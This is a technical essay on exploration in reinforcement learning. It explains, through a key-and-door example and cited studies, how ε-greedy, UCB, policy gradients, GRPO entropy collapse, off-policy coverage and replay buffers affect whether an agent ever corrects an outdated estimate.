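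Many schedules reduce ε linearly. If ε falls from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes and someone unlocks the door at episode 900, the agent can expect only two or three more direct trips before exploration ends. For the agent to expect 13, someone would have to unlock the door by about episode 770.

The number of trips needed also depends on the learning rate. It is 13 at a constant rate of 0.1, which gives old returns less and less weight. With a rate of 1/n, the estimate is the average of every return since training began. An agent that had explored at ε = 0.1 for 1,000 episodes would have found the door locked about 50 times, and it would need 135 trips that return 9 to bring the average above 6.56. At the same ε, that takes about 2,700 episodes instead of 260. Singh and colleagues note that an agent that explores at a constant rate while its learning rate falls to zero ends up still exploring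 but unable to learn from what it finds, which they call "somewhat self-contradictory".

Suppose that reaching the door takes three non-greedy moves in a row, rather than the single choice considered so far, and that each move has probability 0.05. The chance of completing the sequence in an episode is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so 13 completed trips take about 104,000 episodes at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 they take 104 million. An agent with a separate estimate for each move would correct the estimate for the last move first, and that move would then become greedy. At ε = 0.1, correcting the second estimate would take roughly 5,000 more episodes, and the third a few hundred after that, so nearly all the episodes would pass before the first estimate was corrected.

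Exploration also reduces reward. While the door is locked, an agent with ε = 0.1 wastes one episode in 20 on it and loses an average of 0.33 reward per episode, or about 328 over 1,000 episodes. Once the door is unlocked and the agent has corrected its estimate, it gets about 2.32 more reward per episode than agent A and makes up the loss in about 140 episodes. If nobody ever unlocks the door, the agent never makes up the loss. According to Singh and colleagues, an agent whose exploration decays can settle on optimal behaviour but adapts more and more slowly, while one that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never behaves quite optimally.

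### Why training runs fall short

Every real run is finite, and most also violate other assumptions of the theorems. Modern agents store their estimates in neural networks instead of tables, and Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge with representations other than tables. The environments are also too large for an agent to visit every state even once; chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁵ board positions.

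Exploration is often an afterthought. The agent in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores by adding random Gaussian noise to its actions. If an action is a steering angle and the noise is small, the agent tries angles near the one its policy chooses. It would rarely turn left towards a door while its policy steered right towards the key. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that designers often have the agent act with the policy it is training. In games such as chess and Go, it isn't clear which principled exploration rule would suit, and acting with the policy being trained works well. Policies trained by gradient ascent usually explore through their own randomness, which training can reduce.

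Greedy learning has also worked well in practice. Singh and colleagues list successes that include the best backgammon program of the time and systems for controlling lifts and scheduling space shuttle work. In backgammon, at least, the dice give the agent some of the variety that it would otherwise have to get from exploration.

A stopping rule can also make learning look finished while an estimate remains uncorrected. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, study agents that try to maximise the probability of reaching a target. Their convergence proof requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, which a constant ε ensures. As printed, however, their algorithm stops after an episode in which no estimate changes by more than a set threshold. Agent A's prediction errors are all zero, so any trip to fetch the key would satisfy such a rule.

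### Going back to a rejected action

Directed exploration favors actions the agent has little evidence about, usually by giving them a bonus, instead of exploring at random as ε-greedy does. Whether the bonus brings the agent back to an action it has tried and rejected depends on where the designer adds the bonus and whether the bonus can grow again.

One common method adds the bonus to the reward, for example β/√N, where N counts how often the agent has been in that situation and β is a constant. The agent receives this bonus only when it takes the action, so, as Rashid and colleagues point out, the bonus raises the estimates only of actions that the agent has already taken often enough. In their example with rewards of 0.1 and 1, it strengthens a greedy agent's early commitment to one action. It would do the same to agent A, which would collect bonuses for fetching the key while its estimate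 for the direct route stayed at 0.

Rashid and colleagues add their bonus when the agent compares its options, so it can make an action attractive before the agent has tried it. They show that their method can have linear regret without this optimism in choosing actions. But the bonus never grows back, so it would not return agent A to the door later in training.

Upper confidence bounds do bring the agent back. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them with ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration among the popular methods. In the standard form, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

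Q(s,a) + c √(ln t / N(s,a))

where t counts all its choices in the state, N(s,a) counts its trials of the action and c is a constant. While the agent avoids an action, N stays the same and ln t keeps growing, so the bonus eventually exceeds any gap between the estimates.

With c = 10, agent A would make about 13 trips to the locked door in the first 1,000 episodes, compared with about 50 at ε = 0.1. If someone unlocked the door at episode 1,000, the agent would return at about episode 1,130. It would then make 13 direct trips in a row, because each trip raises the estimate by more than it reduces the bonus. The whole correction would take about 145 episodes.

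This depends heavily on c. With c = 1, a reasonable choice if returns lay between 0 and 1, the agent would stay away for about 5 × 10¹⁸ episodes after a single trip to the locked door. Visits to the door also become rarer as a run goes on. After a million episodes with c = 10, the agent could wait up to about 500,000 more before trying the door again.

A designer who expects the environment to change can make the bonus depend on the time since the last trial. With a bonus of √τ, where τ is the number of episodes since the agent last took the action, the agent would try a locked door about once every 44 episodes, however long it had been running. After someone unlocked the door, the agent would need at most about 160 episodes to correct its estimate. But it would keep making wasted trips as long as the door stayed locked.

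Other methods measure uncertainty by training several estimators and checking where they disagree. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two value networks on the same data and make the policy more random in states where the two differ. The method is meant to make separate training runs produce similar behaviour, and across 18 control tasks it reduced the differences between runs by two orders of magnitude. But disagreement can miss outdated estimates, just as counting trials can. Two networks trained while the door was locked would both estimate the direct route's value as 0, and the policy would stay close to greedy.

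### Exploring starts

A designer who controls how episodes begin can use exploring starts instead of random moves during the episode. Each episode begins with a randomly drawn state and action, with every combination having some chance of being drawn, and the agent acts greedily after that first action. If one episode in 20 began with agent A already on its way to the door, the correction would take about 260 episodes, as it does at ε = 0.1.

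Monte Carlo Exploring Starts, the standard algorithm of this kind, updates its estimates from full returns. Researchers long expected it to converge because it is simple, but *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ross and Youssef, 2024) recounts how the question turned out to be harder. A 2002 proof covers a modified version that starts from every state-action pair equally often, updates only the estimate for the starting pair and discounts future rewards. In a 2020 counterexample with only three states, the original algorithm fails to converge with probability 1.

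*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) adds two counterexamples. The first has three states in a ring. In each state the agent can move to the next for a reward of 1 or stay for a reward of 0, and after every action the episode ends with probability 0.1. Moving is always better, and with a discount of 0.9 an agent that always moves has an expected return of about 5.26. One episode in ten starts from a uniformly drawn state and action. The other starts follow a rule that depends on the agent's current policy, and overall the greedy action in each state gets at least as many starts as the non-greedy one. From one set of initial estimates, 99.6% of runs ended with the estimates for both actions in all three states at about 1.615.

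The agent keeps trying both actions in these runs, and the error persists because of the learning rates. The algorithm averages its returns, so each new return changes an estimate less when many came before it. "Move" has received more updates than "stay". When the agent happens to reach the policy of always moving, both estimates are too low and begin to rise, but the estimate for "stay" rises in larger steps. It overtakes the estimate for "move" in one of the states, the agent starts staying there, and its returns fall again. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that, for this version of the algorithm, convergence is restored by dividing the learning rate for each state and action by the probability that an episode starting in that state begins with that action.

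Their second counterexample, a ring of 13 states, uses the version that updates each state-action pair on its first appearance in an episode. They simulated 40,000 runs of a billion steps each. Fewer runs escaped to the optimal policy when the initial estimates were treated as having more past updates. By their fitted formula, the share that escaped fell from roughly 19% to 0.01% as the initial count for "stay" rose from 3,000 to 12,000. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped. Their simulations are strong evidence that the noisy algorithm stays trapped, though they have not proved it.

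Few designers would accidentally use the contrived rules for choosing starts in these examples, but the examples show that an agent's estimates can stay wrong even while data about every action keep arriving. A full return depends on both an action and everything the agent does afterwards, so a good first action can bring a poor return if the agent then behaves badly. Agent A has only one choice per episode, so a trip to the open door always returns 9. In a longer task, making an agent try a neglected action may not be enough to show it what the action could be worth.

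Chen and colleagues obtain a guarantee by making the agent change its policy less often. Their algorithm runs a large batch of episodes from every state and action, averages the returns and only then updates the policy. For tasks in which every policy eventually finishes, they calculate how many episodes are enough to find an optimal policy with a given probability. That number grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, and with the inverse square of the smallest gap between the best action and the next best. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of episodes. A designer has to know something about the gap in advance to use the bound.

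### Policy churn

The calculations for agent A assume a table, in which an action's estimate changes only when the agent takes that action. A neural network stores all its estimates in shared parameters, so an update based on one experience also shifts the estimates for other states and actions. A greedy agent may then change its choice in a state without learning anything new about that state.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes in agents learning to play Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over the roughly ten million updates of a full training run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Much of this churn is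 unrelated to improvement. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after performance had levelled off.

They then tested whether churn serves as exploration. Their agent normally acted at random 1% of the time. In one variant they stopped the random actions after the first 2% of training, and in many games the agent learned about as well as before. In another they kept the random actions but removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by having it act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes reduced performance. When they removed both, performance collapsed in most games.

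A greedy neural network that is still learning therefore explores to some extent, so the agent may keep trying other actions even after its schedule reaches ε = 0. Unlike ε-greedy's isolated random moves, a policy change caused by churn can last for several steps, which gives the agent a better chance of completing a sequence such as the three non-greedy moves above.

Churn probably does much less for an agent in agent A's position. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it favours actions whose estimates are already close to the best, and they found less of it in agents with larger gaps between their estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that updates add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference between two estimates. An action rated 0.5 below the best would then overtake it about 31% of the time, while one rated 6.56 below would do so less than once in ten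 billion times. Under these assumptions, the agent would quickly correct small underestimates but keep large ones. Schaul and colleagues also note that ε-greedy moves may still be what gets an agent unstuck.

Noisy updates to a network whose estimates all depend on the same parameters appear to cause the churn. It persisted when Schaul and colleagues trained on a fixed set of data and, in a separate test, when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with full returns. It fell sharply when they restricted learning to a linear function of fixed features. Agents with simpler function approximators may therefore behave more like a tabular learner, which keeps its old estimates for untried actions when it acts greedily.

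Later work treats churn mainly as a problem. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, argue that unintended changes in values and policies reinforce each other over successive updates. They penalised changes to the network's outputs on data outside the current batch, which reduced churn and improved learning in a range of tasks. This result is compatible with churn helping exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that refreshing the acting network about once every 1,000 updates gave most of the exploration benefit, so an agent can lose much of its churn before its exploration suffers. Still, a designer who stabilises an agent's learning and also sets ε to 0 may remove more exploration than intended.

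Churn stops when the updates stop, and whichever action ranks first then becomes the agent's permanent choice. The stopping point can therefore matter. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied policies that repeatedly improved and deteriorated during training on simulated control tasks. They found that the usual ways of choosing which policy to keep, such as taking the last one, can select a policy considerably worse than the best one from the run.

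## Policies trained by gradient ascent, including language models

Many reinforcement learners never estimate the value of an untried action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, by changing the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. A policy-gradient version of agent A would have a low probability of taking the direct route instead of an entry of 0 for it, and that probability could go uncorrected after someone unlocked the door. Some of these methods also estimate the value of each state, but that estimate averages over the actions the policy takes, so an action the policy almost never takes hardly affects the estimate.

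### What one update does to a rare action

The simplest such learner is the gradient bandit algorithm. It keeps a number θ(a), called a preference, for each action, and takes action a with probability π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b). This is the softmax function, which Boltzmann exploration also uses, but a preference is not a forecast of reward, and only the differences between preferences matter. After taking action a and receiving reward R, the algorithm makes two kinds of change:

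θ(a) := θ(a) + η(1 − π(a))R

θ(b) := θ(b) − ηπ(b)R, for every other action b

Suppose the door is open, the agent takes the direct route with probability 0.001, and the learning rate η is 0.01. A direct trip raises that route's preference by 0.01 × 0.999 × 9, or about 0.09. A key trip lowers it by 0.01 × 0.001 × 6.56, or about 0.000066. In 1,000 episodes the agent makes one direct trip on average, and the 999 key trips reverse about 0.066 of that 0.09 increase.

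Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, write the expected change in a preference as ηπ(a)(r(a) − r̄), where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the action's probability, r(a) is its average reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. For the direct route, r(a) − r̄ is about 2.44, which favors switching, but π(a) is only 0.001, so the preference rises slowly. If the preferences followed their expected changes exactly, the agent would need about 21,000 episodes to reach even odds between the routes, or about 205,000 if the direct route's probability started at 0.0001. Mei and colleagues prove that, on a problem they construct, the learner makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability.

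Designers often subtract a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, from R. With a baseline of 6.56, key trips would not change the preference, and a direct trip would raise it by only 0.024. The expected change is the same as without a baseline. But in simulations where the best action started out rare, Mei and colleagues found that an average-reward baseline slowed learning, because each rare success then produced a smaller update.

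### Why the plain algorithm does not commit for ever

Mei and colleagues proved that the gradient bandit algorithm converges to the best action with probability 1 if its learning rate is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate, which is surprising because the algorithm has no exploration bonus and no schedule.

The proof first shows that the agent can't end up taking a single action for ever, as a greedy learner can. Suppose that after some point it took only the key route. By a standard result on events that happen only finitely often, the probabilities of the direct route over the whole run would then add up to a finite number. Each key trip raises the key route's preference by η(1 − π(key))R, and 1 − π(key) is the probability of the direct route, so the total rise would also be finite. But if both preferences stayed finite, neither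 probability could approach zero, and the agent would take the direct route infinitely often, contradicting the assumption. Because the agent keeps taking both routes, the average update towards the better one eventually outweighs the noise. With three or more actions, a further argument rules out the possibility that the agent alternates between inferior ones.

Each success raises an action's preference in proportion to 1 − π(a), so the increases shrink as the action's probability π(a) nears 1, and the policy commits to the action more slowly. Even if the agent were forced to take the same action in every episode, the combined probability of the others would fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of episodes.

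An ε-greedy schedule of 1/t falls at that rate too, and under it agent A waited about 10¹⁴ episodes. The gradient bandit can recover far sooner because each successful trip makes the next one more likely, whereas the schedule keeps lowering ε whatever the agent finds. Suppose the bandit starts with equal preferences and η = 0.01, and the door stays locked for 1,000 episodes. Its probability of a direct trip falls to about 0.8%. If someone then unlocks the door, the expected changes bring the agent back to even odds in about 2,700 episodes, though the random timing of its trips can easily add another thousand. The recovery time still grows with the number of locked episodes, and after a million of them it would be about 2.7 million episodes.

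A large learning rate removes much of this advantage. With η = 1, the probability of a direct trip after 1,000 locked episodes is about 0.007% and still falling. The agent doesn't reach an even chance of having made its first trip to the open door until about episode nine million. That one trip would raise the probability of a direct trip to about a third.

*Small steps no more* reports a similar pattern in simulations of a bandit with four actions. All ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from optimal after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. An earlier proof required a rate below 0.00007 for this problem. The slow runs are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees eventual convergence but doesn't limit how long it takes.

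The result also assumes a single state, reward distributions that never change, and no two actions with the same average reward. Unlocking the door changes a reward distribution, although one can again treat that moment as a fresh start. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to preferences that depend linearly on features of the actions, but still only for single choices. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the regret over a finite run only when the learning rate is small compared with the gaps between the actions' rewards, and a designer seldom knows those gaps in advance.

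### Faster updates that can lock in a mistake

Slow commitment is a drawback when the agent is right, so researchers have developed faster updates. Natural policy gradient, the prototype for widely used algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusts each update for how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. In the bandit case, it adds ηR/π(a) to the preference for the action taken and leaves the other preferences unchanged. Normalised policy gradient divides the gradient by its length, so steps don't shrink as the policy settles.

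*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that when every action's reward is known exactly, the loss of both methods shrinks exponentially, while the plain algorithm's shrinks like 1/t. When these two methods learn only from the actions they take, each has a positive probability of settling permanently on any of the actions, including the worst. The paper attributes this to a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating.

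In the key-and-door example with η = 0.01, each key trip under natural policy gradient raises the key route's preference by about 0.066, even when its probability is already close to 1. Each key trip therefore lowers the odds of a direct trip by about 6%. If those odds start at 1%, the probabilities of a direct trip over all future episodes add up to about 0.16, so the agent has roughly an 85% chance of never going straight to the door again. A direct trip would multiply the odds several thousand times, because the update divides by a probability of 0.01. The method corrects for rarity on average, but in most runs the agent never makes the direct trip that would produce the correction.

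Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for a learner that sees only the rewards of its own actions. Such a learner cannot converge to the best action with probability 1 and also do so faster than 1/t. Their proofs assume positive rewards without noise. A learner that also knew its policy's true average reward could escape the trade-off, because subtracting that average restores the guarantee of convergence for natural policy gradient. Mei, Dai and colleagues also suggest training several policies from different starting points and keeping the best, which works because separate runs get stuck on different actions.

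### Language models and groups of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often train it by policy gradient on problems where a program can check the result. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the program scores each one. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer accordingly. GRPO needs no value estimate, but the model learns only from how the answers in the group compare with one another.

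If a model produces some alternative with probability 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of 16 answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Even when it does appear, reward contributes no update if all the scores in the group are equal. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the size of the update is the standard deviation of the group's scores multiplied by the contrast between right and wrong answers. They calculate that, in a set of 215,608 maths problems with known success rates, 44% of groups of eight would have equal scores throughout.

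Other groups do change the model without containing the alternative. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive how often this happens. If the model answers correctly with probability μ and a rare kind of correct answer has probability τ, then a group of N contains both right and wrong answers but misses the rare kind with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.9, τ = 0.001 and N = 16, about 80% of groups miss the rare answer and are not unanimous, about 18% miss it and are unanimous, and only 1.6% contain it. In the 80%, rewarding the correct answers that appeared lowers the probability of those that did not, as in the bandit update, so the model can become more accurate while it loses a good alternative.

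Plyusov and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different group sizes and tested it on six sets of maths problems.

| Answers per group | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

At a group size of eight, the model became much more reliable but could no longer solve some problems that it had occasionally solved before. The proposed explanation is that the answers in very small groups are often all correct or all incorrect, so these groups change the model little, while large groups include more of the rare answers. The experiment fits this explanation, although the formula doesn't predict which size should be worst. Giving less weight to groups with many correct answers raised the 256-try figure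 at size eight back to 70.3%. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct answers, even when the model had sampled them.

### Falling entropy

Researchers usually track this narrowing by measuring the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the model's distribution over possible next tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99.9% to 0.1% split has an entropy of 0.008. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a maths model whose average entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

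One suspected cause of the falling entropy is clipping. PPO and GRPO reuse each batch for several updates, and clipping stops those updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than about 20% from its value when the token was generated. A token at 0.001 can then rise only to 0.0012 before the next batch, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. Clipping can't be the whole cause, because Xu and colleagues also ran a version with only one update per batch, where the limits never applied, and its entropy fell in much the same way.

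Rewarding what a language model already does seems to be enough to lower its entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens in answers that scored above their group's average, and finds that less varied training data makes it worse. *EEPO* (2025) describes a loop in which the model mostly samples its dominant kind of answer, is rewarded for it and then samples it even more. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a more severe collapse in models that had spent longer imitating example answers before reinforcement learning.

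The obvious remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. In a language model this can fail badly, because the bonus can spread probability over a huge number of useless tokens. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, used a bonus weight of 0.005, and by step 40 the model was writing nonsense. A weight of 0.001 avoided this but gained little. When they applied the bonus only to plausible tokens, at the points in an answer where the model was least certain, the average majority-vote score on five maths benchmarks was 54.6%, against 49.2% with the ordinary bonus and 48.7% with none. Jin and colleagues instead adjusted the bonus during training to hold entropy near its starting level. Accuracy kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus, so a model can improve without losing its variety.

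Another remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit. *DAPO* (2025) combines separate upper and lower limits with a rule that discards unanimous groups, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the higher limit helped retain entropy in longer training. Discarding unanimous groups saves computation, but it provides no information about answers the model never generated.

*EEPO* changes how answers are sampled. After the model writes half of a group of answers, the method temporarily makes those answers less likely, and the model then writes the other half. On four maths benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.1% with EEPO, against 21.0% with ordinary GRPO, 23.2% with more answers per group and 21.5% with a higher sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes rare choices more common. In a two-way choice, for example, raising it from 1 to 1.5 increases a probability of 0.001 to about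 0.01. But it also makes every other token more random, and most of the probability stays on the dominant answer.

Entropy is only a rough guide to whether a model has stopped considering something useful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a standard set of maths problems. In another run, which used a method meant to preserve entropy, the score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. By then nearly all the model's answers were failing, so most groups of answers gave it nothing to learn from. Average entropy can also stay high because a model varies its wording, even if it never varies one particular step.

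### A step that training never compared

Agents that use tools can narrow their behaviour in the same way. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a research agent to search the web and inspect images over as many as 75 rounds of tool use. Its entropy collapsed while its reward was still below what it could reach, and it increasingly repeated a narrow set of research behaviours. Early choices, such as which source to trust, determined which later searches it could make. The team returned to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumed training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The agent kept improving, but the team also gave it more rounds of tool use, so the bonus may not account for all of the improvement.

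A hypothetical coding agent shows what this could mean for a single subgoal. Suppose its tools often failed when it learned from examples to run a slow checking step before every answer. The tools are now reliable, so half its answers are right whether it checks or not, and each check reduces its reward by 0.1. It skips the check with probability 0.001.

Only 1.6% of groups of 16 would contain an answer that skips the check. That answer would score 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while answers that include the check would score 0.9 or −0.1. After GRPO's scaling, the skip would have an advantage of about +1.2 if the answer was right and −0.8 if it was wrong. Skipping is better on average, but half the time the first skip would make the agent less likely to skip again.

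With 32 prompts per step, a skipped check would occur about every second step, and a long run would probably correct the habit. If falling entropy had already cut the probability of a skip to one in a million, one would occur only about every 2,000 steps on average. If training ended before a skip occurred, the agent would check every time, even though training had never compared checking with not checking.

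Someone who used this agent might well conclude that it valued checking for its own sake. One can ask what agent A would do if its estimates were correct, but this agent has no estimate for skipping the check to correct. The closest question is what it would do after training had compared checking and skipping often enough. An agent would still run the check if it got more reward for the check itself than it lost by running it.

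## What off-policy learning corrects and what it leaves wrong

An agent can learn what an action is worth without taking it. Suppose agent A updates its table from a log of another agent's trips straight to the open door. Each trip returns 9, so 13 of them raise A's estimate for the direct route from 0 to 6.71, just as 13 of its own trips would. In its next episode, A goes straight to the door without having explored.

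An off-policy learner, such as one that uses Q-learning, can learn from data generated by an older version of itself, another agent or a person. An agent that has stopped exploring could therefore still correct its low estimates if someone else's data include the actions it avoids.

### Coverage

According to teaching slides from McGill University, a learner can use data from a behaviour policy μ to evaluate a target policy π if μ has some chance of taking every action that π might take. This basic condition, called the assumption of coverage, requires μ(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0.

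With coverage, the learner can correct for the difference between the two policies by importance sampling, which multiplies each return by the probability of the trajectory under π divided by its probability under μ. Suppose the other agent goes directly to the door in only 5% of its episodes, and agent A is estimating the value of always doing so. Each direct trip then gets a weight of 20 and each key trip a weight of 0, so the average is 0.05 × 20 × 9 = 9. The estimate is right on average but can be extremely noisy. In the earlier variant where the route takes three non-greedy moves in a row, the one episode in 8,000 that contains it would get a weight of 8,000.

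Agent A fetches the key in every episode, so its own data satisfy the condition for the policy it already follows but not for the policy of going straight to the door.

Theorists also measure how good the coverage is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a coefficient C\* as the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the optimal policy takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy does. If 5% of the logged trips are direct, C\* is 20. If 0.5% are, it is 200, and the bound on the number of episodes the learner needs grows in the same proportion. If none are, C\* is infinite, and according to the survey, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no algorithm can then guarantee to do better than the policy that collected the data. Agent A's logs have this problem because they are equally consistent with the door being locked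 or open.

These results apply when values are stored in a table. A neural network needs further assumptions because it has to generalise from the states in the data to others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that good coverage may not be enough for efficient learning from a fixed dataset, even if the learner's function class can represent the correct values. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, lists combinations of assumptions that suffice. In one of them, the function class can represent every update target that its own estimates produce, and the data cover every policy the learner might consider, which few real datasets come close to doing.

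Coverage also doesn't account for the age of the data. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies a learner with old data from an environment that has since changed. It constructs a three-armed bandit in which the old data meet a standard coverage condition but may still be uninformative. Agent A's history has the same defect. If it explored at ε = 0.1 for its first 1,000 episodes, its roughly 50 direct trips provide reasonable coverage, but the door was locked on all of them.

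### Replaying outdated trips

Most off-policy agents that use neural networks keep their recent experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. This uses the data more efficiently and prevents the network from forgetting situations it hasn't met lately. It also means the agent keeps learning from events that could no longer happen.

Suppose agent A keeps its 50 locked-door trips in a buffer. After 13 of the other agent's trips have raised the estimate for the direct route to 6.71, replaying one locked-door trip lowers it to 6.04, and A returns to the key route. If A samples evenly from all the direct trips in the buffer, the estimate settles around their average return, so A needs 135 open-door trips rather than 13 to switch to the direct route. It needed 135 with a learning rate of 1/n too. If nobody supplies open-door trips, replay keeps the estimate at 0 and returns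 it to 0 whenever something else changes it.

A standard buffer discards its oldest entries first, so the locked-door trips eventually drop out. This does not help agent A if it stores its values in a table. The estimate of 0 remains after the trips that produced it are gone, and the buffer then contains only key trips.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) studies the same difficulty in agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. In its test, an agent can finish at one of two places, which at first give rewards of 4 and 2. The experimenters then cut the 4 to 1 and start every training episode inside a surrounding zone that the agent cannot leave. The agent sees the new reward repeatedly but gets no fresh experience of anywhere else. Afterwards, the experimenters start it outside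 the zone and test whether it heads for the place that gives 2.

With a large buffer, the old 4s mix with the new 1s. If the model averaged them, it would keep rating the first place above the second until two-thirds of the first place's samples were new. With a small buffer, the old 4s soon disappear, but so does everything the agent had learned about the rest of the environment. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) concluded that interference from old data is inevitable when an agent uses a large buffer in a changing environment.

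When a new sample arrives, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' agent removes the buffer's oldest sample from the same neighbourhood of states, using a separately trained network to identify neighbours. This removes the old 4s but keeps samples from other places. The change let agents adapt in several small tasks and substantially improved two well-known model-based methods. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) keeps a large buffer and concentrates training on newer states. That also allowed adaptation, whereas clearing the buffer sharply increased the model's errors about what it had learned earlier.

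Both remedies depend on new samples from the place that changed. In the test with two finishing places, the experimenters supply these samples by starting every episode where the change occurred. Agent A gets no such samples, so local forgetting would keep its locked-door trips in the buffer indefinitely, whereas an ordinary buffer would at least drop them.

### Policy confounding

Old data can also keep an agent from losing knowledge. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that a neural network trained only on its current policy's data can lose knowledge it once had, because the policy makes that knowledge redundant. They call this policy confounding.

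The paper's main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can remember earlier observations. The correct goal gives +1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step costs 0.1. Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it no longer needs to remember the colour, since its location reveals which colour it saw. The network can then learn a simpler rule that depends on location alone.

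The rule works as long as the agent stays on its usual paths. Suau and colleagues tested agents in a version of the maze where a patch of ice pushes them from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, an on-policy method, improved at the icy maze at first, then got worse as they committed to one path for each colour. Their scores in the ordinary maze stayed high. To check the explanation, Suau and colleagues swapped the colour in the network's input and measured how much the agent's choices changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the colour strongly affected choices near the end of the upper path, but by 100,000 steps it affected them only at the start.

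Their second task, Key2Door, has a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent can't see whether it is carrying the key and has to infer this from where it has been. In training it always starts near the key and has picked it up by the time it approaches the door, so it learns to treat being near the door as a sign that it has the key. When Suau and colleagues start it near the door instead, it tries to go through without the key. This is the opposite of Agent A's error, which is to fetch a key it doesn't need. Someone who saw only this test might conclude that the agent hadn't learned to collect keys, although it collected one in every training episode.

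The same experiments compared PPO with DQN (deep Q-network), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network and a replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, DQN performed optimally in both the training and test versions of all three tasks, long after it had settled on a policy. With a buffer of only 10,000, its test performance in the Frozen T-Maze declined. The results differed because DQN's exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps, so the small buffer had lost all its exploratory experience by about step 30,000, while the large one kept some until about step 120,000. In a longer run, a large buffer may therefore only postpone the problem.

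Continued exploration helped too. When Suau and colleagues kept ε from falling below 0.1, DQN handled the icy maze even with the small buffer. PPO has no ε, so they replaced 20% of its actions with random ones, and its test performance no longer declined.

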